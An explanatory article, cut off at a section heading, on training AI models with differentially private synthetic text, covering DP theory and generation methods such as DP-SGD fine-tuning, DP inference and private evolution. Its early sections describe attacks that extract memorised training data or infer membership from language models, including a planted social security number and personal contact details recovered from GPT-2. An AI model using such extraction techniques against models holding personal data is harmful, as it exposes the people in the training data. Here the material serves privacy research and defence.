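# Training AI models on differentially private synthetic data: privacy, copyright and fairness

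## Memorisation, differential privacy and synthetic data

Differentially private synthetic data are artificial records that a developer makes from real ones, using a procedure that limits how much any single real record can affect the result. An email provider might use its users' messages to generate artificial ones and train an AI model on those, and a hospital might do the same with patient notes. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey written mostly by Google researchers, describes the goal as data that keep the broad patterns of the original while strongly protecting the privacy of the people whose data were used.

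Training data needs protection because language models retain some of it. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, and its training text may include passwords, diagnoses, private letters or whole novels. Deleting names does not solve the problem, and replacing the real text with machine-written text does not solve it on its own either.

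### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a training example when its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, contain information about that specific example. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to five megabytes of financial news and trained a network to predict the text character by character. When they entered the opening words and the first three digits, the network produced the remaining digits. It had only about 600,000 weights, too few to store the whole corpus, and the researchers had taken care not to overtrain it.

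Researchers call an invented record planted to measure leakage a canary, after the birds in coal mines. Canaries can reveal memorisation even when the model never prints the secret. Carlini and colleagues planted "The random number is 281265017" and ranked it, by the probability that the trained model assigned to it, against the same sentence with other numbers filled in. It came first. They converted the rank $r$ among $|\mathcal{Y}|$ candidates into a score called exposure:

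$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{Y}| - \log_2 r$$

For a nine-digit number, the score runs from 0 at the bottom of the ranking to about 30 at the top. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses the score because comparing likelihoods picks up slight memorisation that tests on generated text miss.

Extraction means recovering training text from a model's outputs. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They generated a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 passages that the model gave unusually high probability, and confirmed that more than 600 were word-for-word training text. One of these contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*,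 describes the near-verbatim recovery of an entire Harry Potter book from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

A short match proves little, because a capable model can produce a short phrase by chance. According to Cooper, the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chance matches occur. OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token stretches of Wikipedia text about 24% as often when it had not trained on them as when it had. A failed extraction doesn't prove that the text is absent, because a model can hold text that no known prompt brings out.

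In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, did this by training a second model to spot differences between the target model's predictions on records it had and hadn't been trained on. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (2023) gives the example of a hospital that trains a cancer predictor on its patients' data. An attacker who succeeds learns that a particular person was a patient there and had, or has, cancer, which can harm that person even if the model leaks no text.

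On large language models the attack is usually weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled up one of the strongest known versions and found that in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. (AUC is the chance that the attack scores a random training record above a random outside one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

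Averages of this kind obscure a large difference between repeated text and text that occurs once. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that a sequence present ten times in the training data appears in a model's output about 1,000 times as often as a sequence present once. Part of the reason is that training adjusts the weights to make each passage more probable, and every further copy repeats the adjustment. That alone would suggest that a sequence's frequency in the output grows in proportion to the number of copies, and Kandpal and colleagues left the much steeper growth as an open question.

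Text that is repeated on the web may also be easier to predict, so observing ordinary models cannot fully isolate the effect of repetition. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment in which they inserted book passages, biographies and other texts into training corpora, choosing at random how often each appeared, from zero to 256 times. In their largest model, the best of four membership attacks on templated biographies reached an AUC of 0.57 for those inserted once, 0.90 for those inserted 16 times and 1.0 for those inserted 64 times. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Even a single appearance carries some risk, since some of the strings that Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 came from just one document. However, a document can contain the same string more than once.

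### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a randomised procedure outputs. It grew out of work on statistical databases. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues considered a trusted server that answers questions about sensitive records and adds random noise to each true answer. Suppose someone asks how many messages in an email archive mention surgery. Adding or deleting one message changes the count by at most one, so noise of a few units makes it hard to tell whether any particular message is there but barely affects a count in the thousands. Questions whose answers can change more when a single record changes need more noise.

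The general definition, for which Dwork and Roth, in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, are the standard reference, starts from two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

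Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its original value, plus a small slack $\delta$. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger protection. Suppose the synthetic corpus has a 1% chance of mentioning Bob's operation when his record is missing. Including his record can raise that chance to at most about 1.1% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 2.7% at $\varepsilon = 1$, plus $\delta$ in each case. Developers usually set $\delta$ below one divided by the number of records.

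In their survey, Ponomareva and colleagues call values of $\varepsilon$ below ten reasonable and values under one strong. These guarantees are very different. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the multiplier is about 22,000, so the inequality would allow the probability of Bob's 1% event to rise to 100%. This is one reason they recommend testing for leakage as well as proving the bound, particularly at the larger values developers commonly use.

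The definition is attractive because it assumes little about the attacker. The bound holds whatever attack they choose, even if they know every other record in the dataset and have outside databases to link it with. *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for private text generation, notes that the bound also directly limits membership inference, because if the output looks nearly the same with and without a record, no test on the output can reliably determine whether the record was included.

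### What counts as one record

Everything above depends on the privacy unit, which is whatever the guarantee treats as one record. Email illustrates how much the choice of unit matters. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) compares three units for a corpus of messages.

If the unit is one email, the guarantee covers each message separately. It gives little protection to facts that appear in many of a person's emails, such as their religion or politics. Bob may mention his operation in twenty messages, but the guarantee limits the influence of only one at a time.

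If the unit of privacy is the sender, all the mail that Bob wrote counts as a single record, so the guarantee covers the twenty messages together. But Alice may write to him, "Hi Bob, I hope your recovery from surgery is going well." That message is part of Alice's record, even though it reveals private information about Bob.

The strictest of the three assigns each email to everyone on it, both sender and recipients. A provider could then tell Bob that anyone holding the trained model would learn almost the same things if every email he ever sent or received had contained different text. The guarantee covers the content of messages but does not formally hide who wrote to whom. To cap each person's influence, the developer has to discard emails until nobody appears in more than a fixed number of them, and each email counts towards the cap of everyone on it. In a toy example with four users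 and five emails, a cap of two per person leaves three emails. Finding the largest permissible subset is computationally intractable in general, so Ganesh and colleagues use a greedy approximation.

Even this unit is only as good as the records of which data concern which person. If one person has two accounts, or a family discusses one member's illness across several mailboxes, some protection remains, but it is weaker. So "$\varepsilon = 1$" means little unless the developer names the unit. The definition of neighbouring datasets also matters, because at the same $\varepsilon$, a guarantee that covers swapping one record for another is about twice as strong as one that covers only adding or removing a record.

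### From private corpus to downstream model

Some synthetic data involve no private records, for instance when a developer asks a general-purpose chatbot to invent customer complaints. Privacy becomes a concern when real records are used to produce the synthetic ones, and Ponomareva and colleagues call the belief that synthetic data are inherently private a common and dangerous misconception. The model that generates the synthetic text can memorise the original records and reproduce near-copies of them. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) reports strong membership inference, and some outright reconstruction, from synthetic text alone, so an attacker does not need access to the model. The protection has to come from applying DP somewhere in the process.

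The usual process runs as follows:

private corpus → generator or synthetic summary → synthetic corpus → downstream model

The generator is the model that writes the artificial records, and the downstream model is the one the developer originally wanted to train. Kurakin and Ponomareva (2024), in *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data*, describe a typical case at Google. They start with a language model trained on public text, fine-tune it on the sensitive corpus under DP, have it write a synthetic corpus, and train a classifier on the result. Other methods don't change the generator's weights and add the DP noise elsewhere.

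People use the word "summary" for two different things, both of which can satisfy DP. Sometimes they mean a full set of artificial records that stands in for the corpus, such as invented emails with greetings and signatures. In the narrower sense, a synthetic summary is a condensed description, such as noisy topic counts, keyword lists or cluster descriptions, from which a model can later write new text. The condensed form has a long history with tables, where algorithms take noisy measurements of the real rows and then construct artificial rows to fit them.

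Only one step in the chain needs to satisfy DP, because anything a developer computes from a DP output alone keeps the same guarantee. This property is called post-processing. To prove it, let $f$ be the developer's computation on the output of $M$, let $S$ be any set of final results, and let $T$ be the set of outputs of $M$ that $f$ maps into $S$. Then $f(M(D))$ is in $S$ exactly when $M(D)$ is in $T$, and the DP inequality already holds for $T$ with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. If $f$ involves chance, as model training does, the argument holds for each outcome of the random choices, and so it holds on average.

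Training a downstream model on the synthetic corpus is one such $f$, so the model and every answer it later gives inherit the protection, however many models the developer trains and however long the training runs. This holds only if nobody uses the private corpus again. A developer who keeps only the synthetic emails that most closely match the real ones, for example, has used it again and has to account for that step separately. The inherited guarantee also covers only the private corpus, so the generator can still repeat anything it had already memorised from the public web.

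### The alternatives

Filtering removes risky documents, or personal identifiers within documents, before training. Removing identifiers is called PII (personally identifiable information) scrubbing. Scrubbing takes little compute and leaves most of the real text in place, but somebody has to know in advance what is sensitive. A scrubber can delete Bob's name but leave an operation, a date and a town, and someone with another database may be able to identify him from those details.

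Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated text, and repetition is the strongest known driver of memorisation. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's training data, but the extraction attack still succeeded. Web corpora deduplicated by document can still contain millions of passages that recur ten or more times across different pages, and only deduplication of shorter sequences will catch these. Carlini and colleagues recommended careful deduplication but warned that it cannot stop every attack. It also does not protect a person whose secret appears only once.

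Rewriting has a model paraphrase each record before training. Although the output looks like synthetic data, each paraphrase depends almost entirely on one original. If Alice's message about the surgery changes, its paraphrase changes too, which DP forbids. *SynBench* leaves one-to-one rewriting out of its comparison for this reason. Such methods either break the guarantee or need local DP, which adds noise to each record separately before the records are pooled. Local DP is a much stricter requirement than the one a trusted organisation holding the whole corpus has to meet.

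The remaining alternative, training the downstream model on the real data with DP-SGD, does carry a DP guarantee. At each training step, DP-SGD clips every example's gradient (the adjustment to the weights computed from that example) to a maximum size, then adds random noise to the total. This is often the easier route for a single, well-defined task, because a synthetic corpus has to serve purposes that nobody may have thought of yet. But the guarantee applies only to that one model, and training a second model on the real data requires another private training run, with further privacy loss. Engineers can also freely read, label and debug a DP synthetic corpus, but not the real data used in DP-SGD.

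## How a private synthetic corpus is made

Developers usually make DP synthetic text by taking an ordinary method of generating text with a language model and adding noise at the step where the private records affect the output. Ponomareva and colleagues fit three families of methods into this pattern. In the first, the developer trains the model on the records and adds noise to the gradients. In the second, the developer puts the records into the model's prompts and adds noise to the choice of each token. In the third, the model generates candidates without access to the records, and the developer adds noise when picking the candidates that most resemble the real records. Other researchers release noisy counts of what a corpus contains and have a model write from the counts, so far mainly to produce reports for people to read.

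Suppose a clinic wants to share its patients' emails, including Bob's message about his operation, with people who build medical software. The method it uses to make a private synthetic version determines how many emails and what kind of model access it needs, and how much synthetic text it can produce.

### Fine-tuning a generator with DP-SGD

The clinic takes a model trained on public text and continues its training on the emails. It first puts a prefix describing the email in front of each one. Ponomareva and colleagues report that one team used "Product type: P | Review score: R" for Yelp reviews, replacing P and R with each review's category and score. The clinic might use "Department: surgery | Subject: complaint". The model learns to continue a prefix with a matching email, so the clinic can later request any kind of email by supplying its prefix. Some teams compute the training error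 only on the text after the prefix, because the model will always be given the prefix.

At each training step, DP-SGD draws a random batch of about $B$ records, computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each, and updates the weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \sigma C z_t\right), \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

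Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The clipping norm $C$ is the maximum length allowed for a single gradient. The vector $z_t$ contains fresh Gaussian noise for every weight, and the noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets the size of that noise relative to $C$.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the clipping norm is 1, and a batch of three emails has gradients (3, 4), (0.6, 0) and (0, −0.5). The gradient (3, 4) has length 5, perhaps because that email mentions a rare drug to which the model gave a low probability. DP-SGD shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the other two unchanged, since both are shorter than 1. The clipped gradients add up to (1.2, 0.3). With a noise multiplier of 1, DP-SGD adds a random number with standard deviation 1 to each coordinate, say −0.4 and 0.9, which gives (0.8, 1.2). Dividing by three and multiplying by a learning rate of 0.1 gives roughly (0.027, 0.04), and DP-SGD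 subtracts this from the weights.

Without the email about the drug, the clipped sum would differ by (0.6, 0.8), a change of length 1. Even if that email's gradient had been (300, 400), clipping would have limited the change to the same length. Because the noise is about as large as the change, nobody can tell with confidence from the new weights whether the email was in the batch. In a batch of three, the noise also hides whatever the emails have in common. Private training therefore uses very large batches, such as 4,096 emails, because the part that the gradients share grows with the batch while the noise stays the same size.

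Every training step depends on the private records and so adds to the privacy loss. Developers normally choose the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ in advance, then use a program called a privacy accountant to find the noise multiplier that keeps the total loss within the limits set by $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Choosing batches at random reduces the loss, because a record outside the batch has no effect on that step.

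With the batch size and number of steps fixed, a smaller corpus needs more noise for the same privacy guarantee, because each record is more likely to enter a given batch. *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 steps with batches of 4,096 on several corpora. With 1.9 million Yelp reviews, each review had about a 0.2% chance of entering a given batch, and a noise multiplier of 0.94 was enough for $\varepsilon = 1$. With 75,316 medical abstracts, the chance was about 5% and the multiplier was 11.3. With 8,396 reviews of machine-learning papers, the chance was nearly 50% and the multiplier was 86.

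Added up over a whole model, the noise can be much larger than the gradients. For the medical abstracts, the noise vector across 140 million weights has a length of roughly 134,000, while the sum of 4,096 clipped gradients has a length of at most 4,096. Training can still work because the noise is spread evenly over 140 million directions, with a standard deviation of only about 11 in each, whereas the gradients partly align and so add up in particular directions. The model has also already learned the language, so it only has to learn how the private text differs.

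After training, the clinic picks a prefix, has the model continue it, and repeats this until it has enough emails. Because of the post-processing property of differential privacy, generating a million emails uses no more of the privacy budget than generating ten, although each additional email eventually helps a downstream model less. The clinic also has to decide how often to use each prefix. If it copies the exact proportions of complaints and appointments from the real mailbox, it is using the private records again and needs to add noise to those proportions. It can avoid this by using all prefixes equally often or by treating the proportions as public.

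DP-SGD limits the influence of each training example, so the developer's choice of what counts as one example largely determines the privacy unit. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that if a trainer splits articles into paragraphs, the guarantee covers individual paragraphs rather than whole articles. Splitting also makes the dataset look larger, so the results improve even though the protection is weaker.

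The main practical obstacle is computing power. Ordinary training needs only the total gradient of a batch, but DP-SGD must also compute the length of each example's gradient. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2024) puts private fine-tuning of GPT-2 Large on the Yelp reviews at 1,764 hours on one graphics processor, and generating 100,000 reviews with the finished model at seven hours. Developers can reduce memory use by processing each batch in small pieces. They can also use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and often gives better results under DP. Tan and colleagues note, however, that LoRA saves little computation because every step still passes through the full model.

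Fine-tuning needs access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for more than about 10,000 records and advise against it for fewer than 5,000 records or for $\varepsilon$ below 1. It is the safest choice when the private text is unlike anything on the public web, because it is the only one of the three methods that teaches the model something new about language.

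### A small generator with a topic histogram

Tan and colleagues wanted the benefits of fine-tuning without training a model with billions of weights, partly because some private text never leaves people's phones, which cannot train models that large. Their generator has 140 million weights. A model this small performs poorly when trained with DP noise, so they did as much of the training as they could on public data.

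The method uses two components built from public text. The first is a list of 1,300 topics, made by grouping Wikipedia's six million pages by similarity and labelling each group with ten keywords. The second is the generator. A somewhat larger public model described 430 million web documents by type, keywords, tone and so on, and the generator was trained to write a document from its description. Neither component depends on private data, so a developer can reuse both for any corpus.

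Two steps use the private records. First, a program assigns each record to its closest topic and counts the records per topic, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every count. The developer then fine-tunes the generator on the records with DP-Adam, a variant of DP-SGD, using the ten keywords of each record's topic as the prefix. To produce the synthetic corpus, the developer divides the desired number of documents among topics in proportion to the noisy counts and prompts the generator with each topic's keywords. If 3% of the noisy total falls under a topic about heart disease, 3% of the synthetic documents will be generated from that topic's keywords.

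The histogram uses some of the privacy budget, leaving slightly less for fine-tuning. For the medical abstracts at $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise multiplier rose from 10.3 to 11.3. But the generator no longer has to learn how common each topic is, only how texts on a given topic read, and its training on public data has already prepared it for this kind of task. That preparation made little difference when Tan and colleagues trained without noise but a large difference at $\varepsilon = 1$, which suggests that its main benefit is resistance to noise.

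A noise level of 10 obscures the topic counts of some corpora more than others. The medical abstracts average 58 per topic, so a typical count is still readable. The 8,396 paper reviews average between six and seven per topic, which is less than the noise. For such a corpus, the histogram can be informative only if the records are concentrated in a few topics, as reviews of machine-learning papers probably are.

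### DP inference

The clinic can skip training altogether, because language models are good at imitating examples in their prompts. A model shown only Bob's email and asked for something similar would probably repeat his details. In DP inference, the clinic therefore makes many such requests in parallel, each with a different email, and merges the responses one token at a time.

For each prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The clinic limits how far any one prompt can push the scores, averages them, and draws a single token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. It appends that token to all the prompts and repeats the process until the new email is complete. There is no separate noise term, because the random draw serves as the noise. Language models normally pick tokens at random anyway, and the draw satisfies DP as long as no single record can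 change the scores by much. (Privacy researchers know this way of choosing as the exponential mechanism.)

The difficulty lies in limiting the scores without ruining them. Most of what determines a score is grammar and general knowledge, and an early method by Amin and colleagues cut off the whole score at a fixed maximum, so it spent privacy on things that every speaker of English knows. It needed 50 to 100 records per synthetic text to write anything coherent, according to Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*. Their own method runs one additional prompt that contains no private record, and clips only the difference that each record makes. If $\phi_{\text{pub}}$ stands for the scores from the public prompt and $\phi_i$ for those from the prompt with record $i$, the combined scores are

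$$\bar{\phi} = \phi_{\text{pub}} + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \text{clip}_C(\phi_i - \phi_{\text{pub}})$$

where $\text{clip}_C$ cuts every difference to between $-C$ and $C$.

For example, a batch might contain 15 emails and have a clipping limit of 1. Bob's email names a rare drug, and the drug's name scores 6 points higher in his prompt than in the public one. Clipping reduces the 6 to 1 and averaging reduces it to 1/15, so Bob's email multiplies the odds of the drug's name by about 1.07, relative to a word his email does not affect. Content shared by all the emails has a much larger effect. If the word "stitches" scores at least one point higher in all 15 prompts, the average rises by a full point and the word's odds go up by a factor of 2.7.

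Vinod and colleagues found that these differences are about ten times less spread out than the raw scores, so they could use a limit of around 1 where the older approach needed 8. For a text of up to $T$ tokens drawn at temperature $\tau$ (a setting that makes the draw more or less random), they prove a privacy loss of

$$\rho = \frac{T C^2}{2 B^2 \tau^2}$$

The quantity $\rho$ is another measure of privacy loss. It is convenient because it adds up from token to token and can be converted to $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. With 500 tokens, 15 records, a temperature of 1 and a limit of 0.95, $\rho$ is about 1, which corresponds to $\varepsilon \approx 8.4$ at $\delta = 10^{-6}$. Doubling the length of the text doubles $\rho$, and doubling the number of records divides it by four.

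The draw also has to avoid the thousands of tokens that make no sense in context. Each is unlikely, but together they come up often enough to spoil a long text. InvisibleInk therefore draws only from the tokens that the model ranks highest when given the public prompt, for instance the top 100 plus about ten that fall just short. Private records aren't used to make this shortlist, so it uses none of the privacy budget. However, a token ranked well below the cut-off cannot appear at that point, even if every record in the batch makes it likely. This could matter for specialist vocabulary, although models can often build an unfamiliar word from common fragments.

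Each record goes into only one batch, so the privacy loss for the whole corpus is the same as for a single text. This also limits the output to one synthetic text per batch. With seven cases per batch, a corpus of 1,013 court cases used by Vinod and colleagues can produce at most 144 texts. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that typical DP inference yields roughly 25 synthetic examples of 200 tokens from about 1,000 private ones at $\varepsilon = 10$. InvisibleInk is therefore a considerable advance, but it still produces far fewer texts than a fine-tuned generator can.

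Some related methods first check whether the public model would have chosen the same token, and use privacy budget only when it would not. This makes it hard to predict before the run how many tokens will use the budget. Others report an $\varepsilon$ calculated from how well the predictions agreed on the actual corpus. One such figure is 0.147, which looks excellent but is not comparable with an ordinary $\varepsilon$, because an ordinary $\varepsilon$ holds for every possible corpus.

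For DP inference, the clinic needs a model that provides its next-token scores. Many open models do, while most commercial services return only finished text. The model also processes the real emails, so it has to run somewhere the clinic trusts. The method suits quick trials and short texts, and the clinic can see results after the first batch. The clinic can also compare each synthetic text with the records behind it, which it cannot do after fine-tuning.

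### Private evolution

Private evolution works with models that return only text. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced the method for images. The idea was that a large model has seen so much public data that it will sometimes produce something close to a private record by chance. Random sampling alone is too slow, so the method uses feedback from the private data to steer the model. Xie and colleagues adapted it to text.

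The model first writes a pool of candidates from prompts that contain no private information. For Yelp reviews, Xie and colleagues used prompts that gave a business category, a star rating and a subcategory such as "Steakhouse", taken from a list that another model had written. A smaller program called an embedding model then converts each candidate and each private record into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each private record counts as one vote for the candidate closest to it. The developer adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the candidates with the most votes, and has the model write variations on them.

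Here is one round for a clinic with 300 emails, using only five candidates to keep the example small. The noise has a standard deviation of 13.26, the value Xie and colleagues used on medical abstracts for $\varepsilon = 1$ over ten rounds.

| Candidate email | Votes | Noise | Noisy votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to move an appointment | 140 | −9 | 131 |
| Asks for test results | 90 | +12 | 102 |
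| Reports pain after an operation | 45 | −16 | 29 |
| Disputes a bill | 20 | +21 | 41 |
| Asks for directions | 5 | +3 | 8 |

The clinic keeps the top three emails, about the appointment, the test results and the bill. The email about pain had more than twice as many real votes as the one about the bill, but the noise happened to push it out of the top three. One of its 45 real votes came from Bob's email. Without Bob's email it would have had 44, and nobody could tell from the noisy count of 29 which was the real number.

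The model now writes three variations on each survivor, either by rephrasing it or by filling in the blanks after a program has deleted half of its tokens. With the three survivors, this makes 12 candidates for the next round. If any of the variations mention surgery, the lost topic can return. Xie and colleagues also vary the requested length a little each time, so that the surviving texts gradually become closer in length to the real ones. After the last round, the candidates with the highest noisy vote counts become the synthetic corpus.

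Adding or removing a record changes one count by one in each round, which makes the privacy loss easy to calculate. Running $T$ rounds with noise $\sigma$ has the same privacy loss as a single round with noise $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, so ten rounds at 13.26 are equivalent to one at about 4.2. To protect each patient rather than each email, the clinic can scale down the votes of anyone who wrote several times so that their combined effect is no larger than that of one vote.

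Votes convey only limited information about the private data, though. For the medical abstracts, Xie and colleagues wanted 2,000 synthetic texts and kept a pool of 8,000 candidates. The 75,316 abstracts gave each candidate only nine votes on average, fewer than the standard deviation of the noise. A candidate needs several times the average to stand out reliably, and the problem gets worse as the pool grows. The developer can ask for more variations afterwards, but Tan and colleagues argue that these contain no more private information than the candidates they came from. They also argue that comparing whole texts by overall similarity ignores details of wording that matter when the downstream model has to write text.

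Writing good prompts also requires knowing what the private data look like, but the synthetic corpus is meant to keep people from reading the private data. Ponomareva and colleagues call this an unsolved question. Private evolution will also do poorly on subject matter that the model has barely seen, because the model's weights do not change.

An advantage of private evolution is that the private emails never reach the large model. Only the embedding model reads them, and the clinic can run that model on its own computers while it buys the candidates from a commercial service. Ponomareva and colleagues prefer private evolution for corpora of under 5,000 records and for $\varepsilon$ below 1, and consider it the only one of the three methods that can work with fewer than 1,000 records.

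The vote can also be the last step of other methods. A developer might fine-tune a generator with $\varepsilon = 9$, produce far more text than needed, and use the remaining $\varepsilon = 1$ for a private vote on which parts of the output best match the real corpus. Voting for clusters of similar texts works better than voting for single texts because it raises each count further above the noise.

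### Private seeds

*Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) proposes a method that resembles private evolution, except that the model writes its candidates from the private records, called seeds. A program masks phone numbers and similar identifiers in each seed, and a model then writes several more abstract versions of it. The method scores each version from 0 to 1 for similarity to the seed, adds Gaussian noise to the scores, and keeps the version with the highest noisy score. A large model writes variations on the chosen versions, and further filters remove outputs that look too close to the originals.

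Ma and Rajtmajer state a DP guarantee for the choice among the versions. The guarantee cannot extend to the final corpus, because the noise affects only which version is chosen, and the wording of every version still depends on a single record, as in any paraphrase. For the medical abstracts at $\varepsilon = 1$, their formula gives the noise a standard deviation of about 5.3, while the scores range from 0 to 1, so the choice is close to random. Almost everything the output reveals about Bob therefore comes through the unprotected wording. The similarity filter also uses the seeds again without noise. The method may still resist attacks in practice, but it belongs with rewriting rather than with the DP methods.

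### Synthetic summaries

Developers of synthetic summaries have mostly wanted to know what people use chatbots for. Clio, a system for analysing conversations with Anthropic's Claude, groups similar conversations and has a model describe each group. To protect privacy, it instructs the model to leave out personal details and drops small groups, but these safeguards can fail under attack. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, rebuilt this kind of pipeline so that all of it satisfies DP.

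Urania converts each conversation into numbers with an embedding model, and a DP clustering algorithm finds the centres of the main groups. Urania publishes only the centres, since a list of who belongs to which group would reveal information about individuals. It then counts the conversations nearest each centre, adds noise, and drops any group whose noisy count falls below a threshold. For the remaining groups, a model reads a sample of conversations and chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each group, adds noise again, and keeps the most frequent. Finally, a model writes a description of the group from these keywords alone.

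In the clinic example, one group of emails might have true counts of 210 for "surgery", 180 for "pain" and 95 for "stitches". One email can change at most five counts by one each, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ for this stage the noise is typically around five, too small to change the ranking. The model that writes the description receives the keywords but no emails, so it cannot reveal anything about Bob beyond what the keywords contain, even if it follows its instructions badly. This is the main improvement over Clio.

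The total $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the amounts for clustering, group sizes and keywords, for example 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. The keyword stage counts only once, even though it runs in every group, because each conversation belongs to a single group. A developer can compile the list of 200 keywords from public conversations without using any of the privacy budget, but the list may then lack terms that matter in the private conversations. Compiling it from the private conversations requires another DP step, which keeps a word only if enough conversations contain it. This step also uses some of the budget.

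Urania protects single conversations, so someone who talks to the chatbot every day gets weaker protection. Its groups also change from one dataset to the next, which makes it hard to tell whether a topic has grown since last month. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, September 2026) addresses both problems. The method fixes a list of concepts beforehand, using public or separate data. It then releases a "semantic plan", a short list of the concepts that matter most in the private corpus, with a noisy total for each.

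Each record can contribute a total weight of at most 1, which may be split among a few concepts. An email about pain after surgery could add 0.6 to "post-operative pain" and 0.4 to "medication". To protect people instead of records, the method adds up the weights from everything a person wrote and scales the totals down if their sum exceeds a fixed maximum. If Bob's twenty emails add up to 12 for surgery and 8 for appointments and the maximum is 2, his contribution becomes 1.2 and 0.8. Noise in proportion to that maximum then hides whether Bob wrote any of the emails. With a short list of concepts, the developer can add noise to every total and publish the largest. With a long list, it is better to use part of the privacy budget to choose the top concepts privately and add noise only to their totals.

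A model writes a report from the plan, and a checking program rejects drafts that mention concepts outside the plan or get the ranking wrong. DP alone does not ensure that the report follows the plan, since a model can invent a trend without violating anyone's privacy. Because the concepts are fixed in advance, the method cannot discover concerns missing from the list, while Urania's clustering can at least partly do so.

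To turn such a summary into training data, the clinic could pick a concept or group at random, with probability proportional to its noisy total, then give the keywords to any public model and ask for a patient's email about them. Repeating this would produce a corpus of any size, with the same privacy guarantee as the summary, because post-processing does not weaken differential privacy. The clinic could use the best model on the market, since the model would receive no private text.

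Such emails would contain no more information about the private corpus than the summary does. Counts for "surgery" and "pain" do not show how patients describe the pain, which symptoms occur together, or how the clinic's staff respond. The public model would fill in these details from its own training data. The emails might be enough to train a classifier that sorts emails by subject, but they could hardly teach a model facts found only in the private corpus.

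There is little direct evidence on how well prompting a model with only a DP summary, such as keyword counts, works. The closest method is one by Nagesh and colleagues from 2024, which Tan and colleagues describe. It learns a noisy distribution over key phrases in the private text, draws sequences of phrases from it, and uses them to prompt a model. The method is hard to extend to long documents because it has to estimate how phrases occur together in sequences of different lengths. Tan and colleagues also use a summary, in the form of a topic histogram, but they combine it with a generator trained on the private text. For images, Ponomareva and colleagues describe two projects that turned private photographs into captions, made DP versions of the captions, and had a model generate new pictures from those. But a caption describes a picture in much more detail than a keyword count describes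 an email.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania's summaries with those of a pipeline without DP. Razeghi measured how well the semantic plans recovered the most important concepts and whether the reports agreed with the plans. Neither evaluation measured whether a downstream model would learn much from text written from a Urania summary or a semantic plan.

The four families compare as follows:

| | Fine-tuning with DP-SGD | DP inference | Private evolution | Synthetic summaries |
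|---|---|---|---|---|
| How private records enter | Training examples for the generator | Examples in the model's prompts | Votes for the most similar candidates | Counts of groups, keywords or concepts |
| Where noise enters | Every gradient step | The random draw of each token | Vote counts in each round | Group centres and counts |
| Access to the writing model | Weights | Next-token scores | Text output | Text output |
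| Amount of text | Unlimited | One text per batch of records | Usually no more than the private corpus | Unlimited |
| Best suited to | Large corpora and unusual subject matter | Quick trials and short texts | Small corpora, low ε and familiar subject matter | Reports on a corpus; little tested for training |

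## What the mathematics guarantees for personal data

A value of ε is hard to judge by itself. Bob, whose email about his operation is in the clinic's corpus, would rather know how likely someone with the synthetic emails is to work out that he was a patient, or what the operation was for. The definition of differential privacy implies limits on both probabilities.

### From ε to the success of an attack

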